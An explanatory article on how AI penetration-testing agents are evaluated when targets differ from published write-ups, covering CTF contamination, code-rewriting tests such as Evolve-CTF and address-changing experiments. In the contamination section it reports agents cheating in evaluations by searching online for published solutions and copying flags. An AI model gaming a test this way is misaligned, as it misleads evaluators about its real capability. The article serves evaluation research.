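# How AI agents adapt attack plans when a target differs from the textbook, and how to test it

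## What can differ between a real target and the write-up

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission, so that the owner can fix the weaknesses before someone hostile finds them. Human specialists have long done this work, and since 2023 researchers have been giving parts of it to AI agents. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, issuing a command through a tool and reading the result before issuing the next command. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counted two papers on such systems from 2023 and 37 from 2025.

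An agent learns a good deal from training data that include manuals, incident reports and accounts of how other people broke into similar systems. But real systems run different versions, settings and defences from the published ones, so the agent will eventually see something its plan did not allow for. It may then revise the plan or continue with a sequence it remembers. To find out which it does, evaluators deliberately alter a target, and they must first decide what to alter.

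### Challenges, write-ups and ranges

Most of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs). A CTF is a security exercise with a deliberate weakness, and exploiting it gives access to a secret string called the flag. Submitting the flag solves the challenge, so grading takes one string comparison, which is much of the appeal when running hundreds of tests. Many of the challenges come from competitions for human hackers. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that the challenges in Cybench, a widely used set of 40, come from such competitions and that many have write-ups online.

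A write-up is a published account of how someone broke into a particular challenge or system. It usually gives the key steps, often the exact commands, and sometimes the flag. Players routinely post write-ups after a competition, so the solutions are "effectively leaked online", as Mahmoud Ghanem of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it in his talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025). He also described what capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) leave out. A typical CTF has a handful of machines that can all see each other, mostly running the same operating system. It has few red herrings, requires little scouting and has almost nobody watching for attacks, so its write-up records an attack in which not much could go wrong.

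Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines where evaluators test multi-step attacks, are the more realistic alternative. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Designers normally plant a route to the goal, though Zero Energy, the subject of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has no planted route. Even ranges can be easier to attack than real targets. In mid-2026 AISI said its own ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and any penalty for setting off an alert.

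### Plans and their preconditions

Research on automated planning offers an exact way to describe how a difference affects an attack. In *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)*, Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues (2017) write each step as an action with a precondition (what must be true before it can work) and a postcondition (what becomes true afterwards). They separate preconditions about the network from those about the attacker's own progress.

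In the running example, the attacker wants control of a web server. The network must allow traffic to reach the server on a certain port, and the program listening there must have a certain vulnerability. The attacker must already control a machine outside the network, and the server must still be running. If all these conditions hold, the attack succeeds with probability 0.5, does nothing with probability 0.49 and crashes the server with probability 0.01. A plan is a chain of such steps, in which the result of one step meets a condition of a later one. If any condition doesn't hold, every step that depends on it becomes impossible.

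An attacker rarely knows the starting state, though the simplest planning methods assume it is known. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) explains that testers discover a network piece by piece and cannot tell how a machine is configured until they have scanned it. In *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, Happe and Cito (2025) add other sources of uncertainty: tools give misleading output, testers hold false assumptions that nothing has yet contradicted, and a failed attack can change the target by locking an account or crashing a server.

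Planners can represent this ignorance as a probability distribution over the target's possible configurations, which each scan or attempt then narrows. An attack graph, by contrast, maps the possible sequences of steps using full knowledge of the system. According to *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an attack graph needs an update whenever something in the system changes, while a plan made under partial knowledge does not, because it doesn't assume a particular configuration. A write-up resembles a single path through an attack graph, since its author wrote it after resolving the uncertainty and often left out the dead ends. An agent that follows it step by step therefore assumes that its target is configured like the author's.

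### Four kinds of deviation

A deviation is any difference between the target and what a reader of the documentation or write-ups would expect. Deviations fall into four kinds, based on which part of the plan they break.

**Appearance** covers the names of files and functions, the layout of code and the wording on a page. When only these change, every precondition still holds and the old method still works, but the agent loses its cues. If it recognised the weakness by a function's name, it now has to recognise it by what the function does.

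**Location** covers addresses, ports and file paths. When these differ from the write-up, the method still works, but with different parameters. For example, the precondition "traffic can reach the server on this port" may be false for the port the agent remembers but true for another. A copied command fails outright, and the agent has to look around for the new value and substitute it.

**Substance** means that the target runs a different version or configuration, or lacks the expected weakness. The old method fails at that step because a precondition about the network is now false, and re-aiming the attack can't fix that. The task can still be solved only if another route exists, and the evaluator has to establish whether one does before drawing any conclusion from a failure. Changes are classified by their effect, so a new version number on software that still has the old flaw is only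 a change of appearance.

**Defence** includes both static controls and people or systems that respond to the attack. Static controls, such as a filter that blocks certain traffic, make a precondition false from the start. Unlike with a change of substance, the weakness may still be there, so the agent should look for another way to reach it before giving up on it. Defenders who respond are harder to fit into the scheme, because a fact the agent has established may stop being true. Speicher and colleagues let the defender move once, before the attack begins, and hold the network fixed after that. Against a defender who responds, a method may work the first time and fail the second, or it may work but make the attacker lose a foothold gained several steps earlier.

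Sorting changes this way helps interpret an agent's failures. Brittleness is loss of success caused by a deviation that leaves the task solvable. If the change removed the only solution, failure is the correct result and doesn't count against the agent. Changes of appearance and location are less likely to cause this problem because they produce a challenge family, which is a challenge and its altered versions, all solvable by the same underlying method. The tool Evolve-CTF generates such families. A change of substance usually takes the target out of the family because the method has to change too.

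### Two explanations for one flag

An agent that recovers the flag from a public challenge may have worked out a plan from what it observed, or it may have repeated a memorised sequence of steps from its training data without fitting them to the target. On an unaltered target, both approaches can produce the same commands in the same order, and both produce the same flag. He et al. conclude that pass-or-fail scores cannot separate real capability from a good fit to the benchmark.

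Memory may still explain an agent's success because of contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. Happe and Cito point out that walk-throughs are common in training data and unusually well suited to it, since they set out steps, reasoning and tool use in much the same form as an agent's own work. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) looked for the effect of contamination by running the same agents on old public challenges and in live competitions, where nobody had yet published a solution. The agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. The rates themselves are of little interest now because the models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, have long been superseded. Interpreting the gap is still a problem, since the live challenges may just have been harder, and Lee and colleagues accept that they cannot separate difficulty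 from contamination.

To hold difficulty constant, they also had two of the models attempt the public challenges again, with an added instruction not to use pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the assignment. Successes fell from 49 out of 360 to 35. This suggests that recall had helped, but the instruction could not remove what the models had memorized, and it may also have discouraged them from using ordinary expertise.

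Looking up a solution during the test is a separate problem, which Hamin and Edelman (CAISI, 2025) class as solution contamination. It can affect challenges published after the model's training ended. When Lee and colleagues gave one of their agents a web search tool, its success rate on the public challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to use published answers, 63 of which copied the flag directly. CAISI found far less of this in its own Cybench logs, where at least 0.3% of runs succeeded this way. For more recent models, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model tested attempted to cheat, and that searching online for solutions was a common method. Evaluators can prevent lookup by cutting off internet access, but no comparable step removes what a model already remembers.

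*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on where flags come from, and its results look reassuring at first. It examined 1,435 attempts by six 2026 models on 240 challenges. Of the 1,056 flags recovered, 72.9% followed an attack that the agent had carried out on the target, and another 10.9% came from reasoning that human reviewers could verify. The remaining 16.2% had no such support. In 151 of those cases the flag was lying exposed, and only 17 involved recall or lookup.

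So current models seldom recite a flag from memory. This way of counting cannot show whether they use a memorised method, because an agent that runs such a method against an unaltered target has still carried out an attack and is counted in the 72.9%.

Asking whether the agent knows the procedure does not help much, partly because an agent can know a procedure and still fail to carry it out. Milner and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach its target but found the organisers' write-up online, which gave it the full procedure and the flag without its having executed any of the steps. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, report success of about 70% on tests of security knowledge and 20–40% in contests where agents attack and defend at once. These are different tests on different scales, so the size of the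 gap means little, but the lower success in the contests is consistent with agents failing to apply what they know.

An agent can also know the procedure and still do real planning. Good human testers rely on remembered patterns all the time. Happe and Cito argue that much of penetration testing is pattern-matching, and that it works because targets resemble one another. According to industry studies, over 90% of Global Fortune 1000 companies use the same directory software. An agent that recalls a procedure, treats it as a hypothesis and checks it against the target is doing the job properly. Evaluators can distinguish this from recitation only when the hypothesis is wrong, so they build targets where it will be.

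### One plan, four surprises

Suppose an agent has learned from a write-up for a small network with a web server and a database server. Its plan has four steps: find the login page on the web server, use a weakness in that page to read a settings file, take a database password from the file, and log in to the database to read the flag. The evaluator has changed one thing about the target at each step.

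| Step | What the agent meets | Persistence | Replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the login page | Location: nothing answers on the usual port | Repeats the request to the same port | Checks which ports do answer, finds the page and keeps the rest of the plan |
| Read the settings file | Appearance: the page's input fields have unfamiliar names | Sends the request with the names from the write-up | Works out which field does the same job and uses that |
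| Take the password | Substance: the file contains no password | Searches the file again, or tries the password from the write-up | Gives up this step and looks for another way to the database from the access it has |
| Read the flag | Defence: a monitoring system cuts the connection | Reconnects in the same way and loses the connection again | Treats the cut as a response, checks what access is left and reconsiders the route |

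Replanning means changing the next steps or the whole route because an observation contradicted the plan. A service on a different port calls for a small change, while a missing password calls for a large one. Each episode's surprise point is the moment in the transcript when an observation first contradicts the agent's stated or implied plan. This moment is clear when the expected port doesn't respond. It may be less clear when fields have been renamed, because a page can accept a request with the wrong field name and return something that looks normal.

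Repeating a failed attack can be sensible. In the example from Speicher and colleagues, the attack does nothing 49% of the time even when every precondition holds. Suppose an agent starts out 90% sure that the weakness is present, that attempts are independent, and that the attack always does nothing on a target without the weakness. By Bayes' rule, the agent's confidence should fall to 82% after one failure, 51% after three and 20% after five. Somewhere in that range, testing the assumption becomes more sensible than trying again, and an agent that sends the same request a tenth time is no longer learning from the replies.

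How much this affects an agent's score depends on the token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write in one run before the evaluator stops it. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run. With that budget, an agent can waste many tokens on a dead port, find the right one late, and still get the same score as an agent that looked for the right port immediately.

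## Changing how a challenge looks while keeping its solution

Of the four kinds of deviation, a change of appearance is the easiest to make safely, because software can rewrite a challenge's code without changing the weakness in it. Software testers already have a technique for this, called metamorphic testing. They alter an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer, then check whether the program's answer changes as it should.

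According to *Bug or not Bug?* (2023), Chen and colleagues proposed the technique for programs whose correct output is hard or impossible to establish. Suppose someone wants to test a route planner without knowing the true length of any journey. On a map with only two-way streets, swapping the start and the destination should leave the shortest distance unchanged. If the planner gives two different distances, at least one is wrong. Testers call this kind of rule a metamorphic relation. A planner that obeys the rule may still be faulty, since it could give the same wrong distance both times. Researchers have proposed many such rules for language models, and *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a collection of 191 from earlier research on language processing.

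In a CTF, the evaluator already knows the flag, so the benefit is that altering a challenge easily produces new ones with known answers. The rule also has to allow for chance, because an agent may solve a challenge on one run and fail it on the next. Let p be the probability that an agent solves the original, and p′ its average probability of solving the altered versions. If the alterations preserve the solution, an agent that relies only on what the program does should have p′ = p. An agent's brittleness is p − p′.

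### How Evolve-CTF builds a family

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) applied metamorphic testing to CTFs, apparently for the first time. Its tool, Evolve-CTF, rewrites the source code of challenges written in Python. One example is Dynastic, a Cybench challenge that supplies a short encryption program and a message encrypted with it. The program shifts each letter along the alphabet by an amount that depends on its position in the message, so the solution is to shift every letter back. Renaming the program's functions or adding irrelevant code around them doesn't change this solution.

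The tool can make the following changes:

- **Renaming** replaces the names of all the original variables, functions and classes with programming terms or with random strings in various languages.
- **Inserted loops** never run, because their outermost condition is false or their range is empty. The expressions can be complicated enough that a reader has to work this out.
- **Inserted conditionals** either have a false outer condition or wrap working code in an error handler that changes nothing.
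- **Inserted functions** are redundant, though some have names that resemble those nearby.
- **Inserted comments** are either plausible English remarks about programming or gibberish.
- **Combined insertions** apply the last four changes in sequence. Each gets a limited allowance, so the file ends up about as long as it would after one kind of insertion.
- **Obfuscation** uses a third-party program, PyObfuscator, to rename everything, encrypt the text strings and compress the result.

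The code that never runs can reuse names from the original challenge, which makes it look relevant.

The tool applies one of the five insertion options or none, which gives six possibilities. It can also apply renaming beforehand, obfuscation afterward, both or neither, so a family has 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions, including the untouched original. Honarvar and colleagues arrange them as a tree in which each version adds one change to its parent. Comparing a version with its parent gives the effect of that change on top of the earlier ones.

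Evolve-CTF then uses each challenge's reference solution to confirm that every version is still solvable. This check can't show how an agent reached the flag. Most of these challenges come from InterCode-CTF, where Milner and colleagues could trace a median of only 64% of recovered flags to an executed attack.

### What the models solved

InterCode-CTF contains 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice platform that *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) describes as high-school level. Honarvar and colleagues started with 38 Python challenges from InterCode-CTF and Cybench. They kept those that slightly older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, could solve reliably, then dropped several for technical reasons, such as faulty reference solutions. That left 14 from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench.

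They tested nine models released between June and December 2025, among them Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Four of the models also ran at a high reasoning setting, making 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted each version five times, with a limit of 200,000 tokens and three flag submissions per run. Every figure in the table below therefore summarises 1,040 attempts.

| Change to the code | Without renaming | With renaming |
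|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| Comments | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| Conditionals | 95.1% | 91.0% |
| Functions | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| Loops | 88.5% | 81.2% |
| Combined insertions | 64.0% | 55.7% |
| Obfuscation only | 28.4% | 27.1% |

Combining the four insertions lowered the success rate much more than their separate effects would suggest. The drops from using each one alone add up to 17.1 percentage points, which would leave a success rate of about 81%. The actual rate was 64.0%, even though the combined version wasn't any longer than the others.

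Renaming followed a similar pattern, with a drop of 0.7 points on the original code, 7.3 points when the file also contained inserted loops, and 8.3 points on top of the combined insertions. One likely explanation is that meaningful names help an agent tell the working code from the clutter, and an agent reading a short, clean file doesn't need that help. The size of the last drop, from 64.0% to 55.7%, is uncertain because the 90% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

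Agents also made nearly twice as many tool calls on the versions with combined insertions (8,776) as on the originals (4,440) or the renamed versions (4,535). They mostly ran Python and printed whole files on the originals, but on the cluttered versions they made 1,786 calls to a text-search tool that hadn't been among their ten most-used tools before. They were looking for the relevant lines and reading around them, as a human analyst would in a long file.

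Obfuscation had by far the largest effect. All 12 obfuscated versions had success rates between 22.9% and 28.8%, and even these rates overstate how well agents handled obfuscation. Three of the 16 challenges require little more than running the supplied program, which works equally well when obfuscated, and agents solved them almost every time. Those three challenges account for nearly 19 percentage points of the success rate. On the other 13, the success rate under obfuscation alone was only about 12%.

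*Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) found the same threshold in another security task, extracting network addresses from source code. Renaming and dead code made little difference, but the models failed when encryption was used, even when the key was in the code. Encryption arguably changes more than appearance, because a plan that starts with reading the source has the precondition that the source is readable, which is false until the agent unpacks the file.

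### Memory, effort and easy tasks

Renaming hardly reduced the agents' performance, which is good evidence against the crudest form of recitation, where agents find solutions by recognising names in the code. But Evolve-CTF rewrites only the code, so the task description still identifies the challenge and the flag is the same. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave models only the descriptions of 27 picoCTF challenges. Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced two of the flags exactly (7.4%).

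However, remembered flags probably don't explain much of the success in Evolve-CTF. An agent that knows the flag doesn't need to read the code, so obfuscation shouldn't stop it. The 12% success rate on the obfuscated challenges that require some analysis is therefore a rough upper limit on how often agents remember the flag, unless they hold back flags they can't confirm. This limit doesn't apply to remembered methods, which work just as well on a renamed program.

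Benkraouda and colleagues also renamed challenges or paraphrased their descriptions, which Evolve-CTF leaves unchanged, then reran three models on the challenges each had already solved. Success fell by at most 5 percentage points on picoCTF and by 7.7 to 30 points on NYU-CTF, a harder set of competition challenges. If the models had been using names and descriptions to recall solutions, one would expect the larger drop on picoCTF, where they could recite some flags, rather than on NYU-CTF, where they recited none. Chance is a more likely cause of at least part of the drop. Each model had one new attempt at each task it had solved once, so its starting rate was 100% by construction and chance could only lower it. This effect would be larger on harder tasks. Honarvar and colleagues avoided this problem by using one group of models to choose challenges and another to measure the starting rate.

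The larger difficulty with Evolve-CTF's results is the token limit. Of the failed runs, 97.9% exhausted their 200,000 tokens, 1.1% submitted three wrong flags, and 1% hit a message limit. An agent that was one step from the flag when its tokens ran out therefore counts the same as one that had made no progress. Honarvar and colleagues describe a run in which DeepSeek V3.2 correctly identified an obfuscated file as compressed, but wrote a script with a syntax error to unpack it. The model tried several other approaches before producing a working script, and by then it had too few tokens left to finish. In another run, the first script worked and the model solved the challenge fairly easily.

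Honarvar and colleagues conclude that the alterations make models work harder but seldom lead them to wrong answers. The range of tools used in the cluttered versions supports this, because an agent replaying a fixed sequence wouldn't have started searching the file. The 97.9% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that repeats the same useless step until it is cut off also exhausts its budget. Counting how runs ended can't distinguish such an agent from one that needed more time, so the drop from 98.0% to 64.0% is best read as the combined effect of extra work and a fixed limit, with repeated useless steps contributing an unknown amount.

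The challenges were also deliberately easy, since disguising a task that models already can't solve reveals little. But with a starting success rate of 98%, the results can miss real harm to performance. If an agent has far more ability and budget than a task needs, renaming could make the task noticeably harder without causing a failure. Some of the challenges may also have allowed shortcuts. Five can be solved by working out a password from a check written into the program, and renaming leaves the password logic just as visible. PyObfuscator encrypts text strings, so some of its effect may come from hiding information that agents had been reading directly.

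### Newer models and more natural changes

Newer models have replaced all the ones that Honarvar and colleagues tested. The best evidence on these newer models comes from *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), which uses CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks built from real open-source projects. In the paper's version of these tasks, an agent receives a project's code and must produce an input that triggers a known vulnerability.

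Zhu and colleagues had noticed that an agent could succeed on one version of a project and fail on the next, although both versions did the same thing and had the same flaw. In one case, the developers had only moved some shared code into a separate function. So Zhu and colleagues collected 21 kinds of edit that programmers commonly make, such as moving repeated code into a shared function or checking the values that functions return, and had a coding model apply them to CyberGym projects. To check the results, they ran each project's own tests, compared its behaviour on a large set of automatically generated inputs, and confirmed that the known attack still worked. For comparison, they applied six artificial edits like those in Evolve-CTF, including renaming and adding dead code.

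The nine agents each paired one of seven models with a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Their average success rate was 32.8% on the original code, 26.9% after artificial edits and 19.1% after natural ones. Even the strongest agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 63.3% on the original code to 45.0% after artificial edits and 36.8% after natural ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 lost 55% of its original successes under the natural edits, more than any other model in the same harness.

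Renaming did much more harm here than in Evolve-CTF, cutting GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 63.3% to 30.0%. The choice of new names probably explains the difference. Evolve-CTF draws them at random, which removes information, while Zhu and colleagues had a model write names to suit the surrounding code, and many were misleading. Renaming did less damage when they used fixed rules to choose the names instead. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found a related effect in Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes explained correctly what a piece of code did but still repeated the false name in the same answer. The 97.3% for renamed challenges therefore shows that agents can do without informative names, but it is little evidence of how they cope with misleading ones.

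Of 109 failed runs by GPT-5.6 Sol on six tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that 80% ended with a wrong answer and 20% ran out of budget. On six of the most damaging edits, raising the budget from $2 to $8 per task reduced the gap between original and altered code from about 34 points to about 20, so most of the loss remained. Benkraouda and colleagues, working with unaltered challenges, similarly found that extra budget or persistence rescued only 10–15% of failures.

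Honarvar and colleagues may still be right about effort, because the two tests gave agents different feedback. In Evolve-CTF an agent can run the program and see whether a flag comes out, so it has good reason to continue until it finds one. Zhu and colleagues let agents read the code but not build or run the project, so an agent that misunderstood the code couldn't find out and would naturally stop with a wrong answer. They also used few tasks. The success rates suggest about ten with three runs each, all chosen because GPT-5.6 Sol could solve them given enough budget. On eight other tasks picked at random, the same model's success rate fell by a similar amount, from 66.7% to 36.6%, so the choice of tasks probably didn't cause the drop.

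Zhu and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the altered code before analysing it, and told it which edit they had made. It recovered 25.9 points on the artificial edits but only 3.5 on the natural ones. Artificial edits are apparently easy to undo once an agent is told about them, so low scores on such tests may partly reflect agents not trying to clean up the code first.

Only repeated runs can show how much of a drop is due to chance. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this for ordinary software repair by running eight agents on 54 tasks, 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 altered versions, for 17,280 runs in total. Success fell by at most 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of agent and task set. On any single task, 20 runs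 per condition could detect only changes of about 25 points or more. Evolve-CTF's five runs per version are therefore enough for averages over many challenges but too few for conclusions about one agent on one challenge.

Even where success rates barely changed, costs often rose. On one of the two task sets, successful repairs cost up to 23% more after the alterations. Mahmud and colleagues also found that one agent checked the project's change history, saw that the latest update had introduced the odd code, and restored the earlier version. Evaluators who want to test how agents handle the altered code itself have to remove such traces, which is why Zhu and colleagues reset the modification dates on their altered files.

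*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), by contrast, reports better results on altered challenges than on fixed ones. The altered versions had distractor code, new flags, and different ports and file paths. Over four attempts per challenge, the model Qwen3-Coder solved 211 of the altered challenges and 169 of the fixed ones. The paper suggests that variety prevents overfitting to the environment, but it is hard to see how that applies when the models were being run rather than trained. Since everything changed at once, the comparison can't show which change helped, and nobody seems to have reproduced the effect.

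### Recognition without replanning

All of these tests keep the method of attack fixed. An agent that recognises the weakness in an Evolve-CTF challenge can use the standard attack from beginning to end, and nothing it learns about the weakness will contradict its plan. At most, it will find that the source is cluttered or unreadable, and it may then search the file instead of reading it through, or unpack it first. These adjustments change how the agent gets at the code, but the attack stays the same. An agent could therefore score highly while knowing only one way to exploit each weakness and having no alternative if that way fails.

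Generating more versions doesn't help with this, because the 16 families contain 384 challenges but only 16 underlying problems. Wan (2026), in *VAST*, a system that generates security exercises from known vulnerabilities, warns that cosmetic rewriting can make a test set look more varied than it is. Wan also treats randomising surface details as a way to reduce the influence of memorised solutions, not as proof that the influence is gone.

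Planting misleading evidence comes somewhat closer to testing replanning, because an agent that believes a false clue has to notice its mistake and return to the real problem. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) added false clues, such as fake flags and links to pages that lead nowhere, to 11 web challenges. It left the weakness, solution and flag of each challenge unchanged, so the original attack would have worked throughout. Agents that still found the flag typically took about 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens than on the clean version. The effect on success varied widely, from none to the loss of every challenge a model had previously solved.

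## Changing addresses, ports and file locations

When locations change, some remembered commands fail even though the attack itself is still sound. The most controlled test of such changes alters only addresses. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) reassigned the addresses of machines and subnets (smaller networks within the larger one) in a simulated company network, and compared nine attackers on a version that none had seen in training.

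Most of these attackers are reinforcement learning agents, not language models. They learned by trial and error guided by numerical rewards, and practised only on this network. They are a useful comparison because the researchers know exactly which addresses the agents had seen before, which they can't know for a model trained on much of the internet.

### One network, six sets of addresses

The study uses NetSecGame, a simulator in which the attacker has to steal data by finding the server that holds it, taking control of that server and sending the data out. The network has five client machines and five servers in separate subnets, and a firewall lets the clients reach only three of the servers. The attacker starts on a random client and also has a machine on the internet.

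At each step, an agent sees only the networks, machines, services, data and blocked connections it has discovered so far, and which machines it controls. It can scan a network, look for services on a machine, exploit a service, look for data, or send data from one machine to another. Each action needs arguments, such as the machine to act from and the machine to act on, and the game accepts only arguments the agent has already discovered.

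With N = 11 machines, M = 4 networks, S = 13 services and D = 5 data items, the number of possible actions is NM + 2N² + NS + N²D = 1,034. Each machine can be unknown, known or controlled, and each of 42 other items can be known or unknown, so there are 3¹¹ × 2⁴², or about 7.8 × 10¹⁷, possible states. No agent can learn a separate response to each state, so it has to treat some states as alike. The study tests whether it does this when only the addresses differ.

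An agent earns 100 points for success and loses one point for each step and more for failed actions. A run ends after 100 steps. The return, which is the total for a run, is at best 95 and around −100 for an agent that never succeeds. The trained agents practised on five versions of the network and were then tested on a sixth, which had the same services, data and firewall rules.

| Agent | Training | Win rate | Average return | Average steps |
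|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 6.0% | −100.9 | 98.5 |
| DQN, one buffer | 5,000 runs | 2.1% | −106.7 | 99.0 |
| DQN, two buffers | 5,000 runs | 3.1% | −104.5 | 97.8 |
| DDQN | Until learning converged | 0% | −99.0 | 100.0 |
| Reptile | 100,000 runs | 2.8% | −105.9 | 98.9 |
| MAML | 100,000 runs | 40.0% | −50.8 | 84.8 |
| Conceptual | 331,000 runs | 65.5% | 62.0 | 67.1 |
| LLM-BERT | Logs of ReAct's runs | 51.6% | −6.5 | 57.7 |
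| ReAct | None on this game | 95.1% | 63.9 | 31.2 |

The conceptual agent's return of 62.0 isn't comparable with the others. Under the game's own scoring, its return would be about −2, given its win rate and the length of its wins. Elsewhere the paper reports its return as 620.83, which fits the special training reward of 1,000 points per success, so 62.0 is probably that figure divided by ten.

### Why the trained agents failed

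DQN and DDQN are conventional reinforcement learning methods in which a neural network estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The DQN agents learn from a buffer of past experience, and one of them keeps a second buffer for steps that made progress.

DDQN appears to depend on addresses, but its reported results conflict. It uses a pretrained text encoder to turn a description of the current state into a list of numbers, and learns from those. It won every run on the five training networks and none on the sixth. When Ondřej and colleagues encoded states from one network under four address ranges, the results formed four separate clusters, so the agent's input for a familiar situation changed markedly when the addresses did. However, a later passage in the paper gives DDQN's win rate on a training network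 as zero. If that figure is correct, the agent had little ability for new addresses to disrupt.

Memorised addresses can't fully explain the DQN agents' results, at least not directly, because their inputs contain no addresses. The agents use 12 features, such as the number of services on a machine and whether the agent already controls it. On a network they had trained on, the two versions won 25% and 35% of runs. On the sixth network they did worse than random choice. This may be because an agent that always takes its top-rated action can spend a whole run on useless steps if its ratings are poor, while a random agent would eventually try something else.

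The conceptual agent benefits greatly from representing machines by role. Before it learns anything, fixed rules replace each address with a description, such as "a machine we control that accepts remote logins". The agent learns which actions work on machines that fit each description, and software translates its choice back into a real address. A network with new addresses produces the same kinds of description, so what the agent learned still applies.

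One drawback is that several machines may match the same description. The software then picks among them, typically at random, which may be part of the reason wins took about 50 steps. The agent also did worse on the new network than in training, where four of its five runs had reached a win rate of 95%. And it didn't have to discover that addresses don't matter, because the people who wrote the rules had already decided that.

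MAML and Reptile instead use meta-learning, which looks for a starting policy that can adapt to a new network with a little practice. Each practised for 150 runs on the sixth network before the scored runs began, which an agent could seldom do on a real target. MAML then won 40% of the scored runs, while Reptile, whose training never stabilised, won under 3%. MAML's inputs are almost the same as DQN's, so its advantage over DQN probably comes from the extra practice and from 20 times as much training.

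### Earlier work on unfamiliar networks

*Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) had already reported this weakness in agents that defend a network. The researchers swapped the names and operating systems of a few machines, which left the network equivalent to the original. All six trained agents did worse, with penalties rising by 30% to 213%. A simple rule-based defender scored within a few percentage points of its earlier result, so the altered network was not much harder to defend. Each machine had a fixed position in the trained agents' input, and the agents had learned facts about those positions that were no longer true after the swap.

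*NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) made such memorising harder by shuffling machine and subnet numbers at the start of every run. It also compared two designs, one with a separate input position for each machine and one that applies the same calculation to every machine. Both did about equally well on the training networks, but the second did better on networks of a different size and layout.

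An agent that succeeds on unseen networks can still have narrow abilities. Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, trained an agent that could solve new arrangements of its network, but only if the number of machines stayed the same. It was also limited to the attack methods from its training.

The best results on changed ports come from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*. They trained agents on 20 machines with different known vulnerabilities, then made three variants of each, keeping the vulnerability but changing details such as ports, services and operating system versions. Agents trained with two existing methods broke into 14% and 44% of the variants. They then had a language model write plausible scan results for differently configured machines, and trained agents on these results with MAML. With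 five synthetic machines per vulnerability, success rose to 92% without any practice on the test machines, and using eight machines gave no further improvement.

Ondřej and colleagues' DQN agents also trained on five variants, so variety alone evidently doesn't guarantee transfer. The task in *Mind the Gap* was simpler, however, because each run had only one target machine. The agent had to recognise the right exploit but didn't have to choose among machines or find a route through a network.

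### Why the language model did best

The most successful agent in NetSecGame uses ReAct, a way of prompting a language model, with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. At each step the model receives the rules, some example actions, a text description of everything discovered so far, and its last ten actions with their outcomes. It analyses the situation, then names one action and its arguments in a fixed format. The agent won 250 of 263 runs, in about 28 steps on average.

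It had two advantages over the trained agents. The description contained the addresses it needed, and it presumably already knew to scan a network before attacking the machines on it. The DQN agents had to learn the order of the steps, and which details to ignore, from a few thousand runs.

But ReAct had not trained on any of the six networks, so the sixth was no newer to it than the other five. Its 95.1% therefore doesn't measure how well it transferred a plan from one set of addresses to another. The figure is a score on one version of the game, and ReAct's win rate varied a good deal across the other versions.

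LLM-BERT allows a better before-and-after comparison. Here gpt-oss-120b still analyses the situation, but smaller language models choose the action and fill in its arguments. Ondřej and colleagues trained these smaller models on logs of ReAct playing the five training networks. The agent won 52.2% of runs on one of those networks and 51.6% on the sixth, so the new addresses barely affected its success rate. It failed in nearly half its runs for some other reason, probably the smaller models, because ReAct did far better with the same kind of analysis.

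Both agents tended to lose by getting stuck. In 12 of its 13 losses, ReAct used up its allowance of invalid actions, after an average of about 96 steps. Losing runs also contained more repeated actions than winning ones, although ReAct could see from its last ten actions that they weren't working. Ondřej and colleagues suggest that the agents failed at execution, not planning. That is plausible if the model was getting the format wrong, but an action can also be invalid because it names a machine the agent hasn't discovered. If the model had taken that address from the prompt's examples or its training data, this would be recitation on a small scale. The count of invalid actions combines both kinds of error, so telling them apart requires reading the transcripts.

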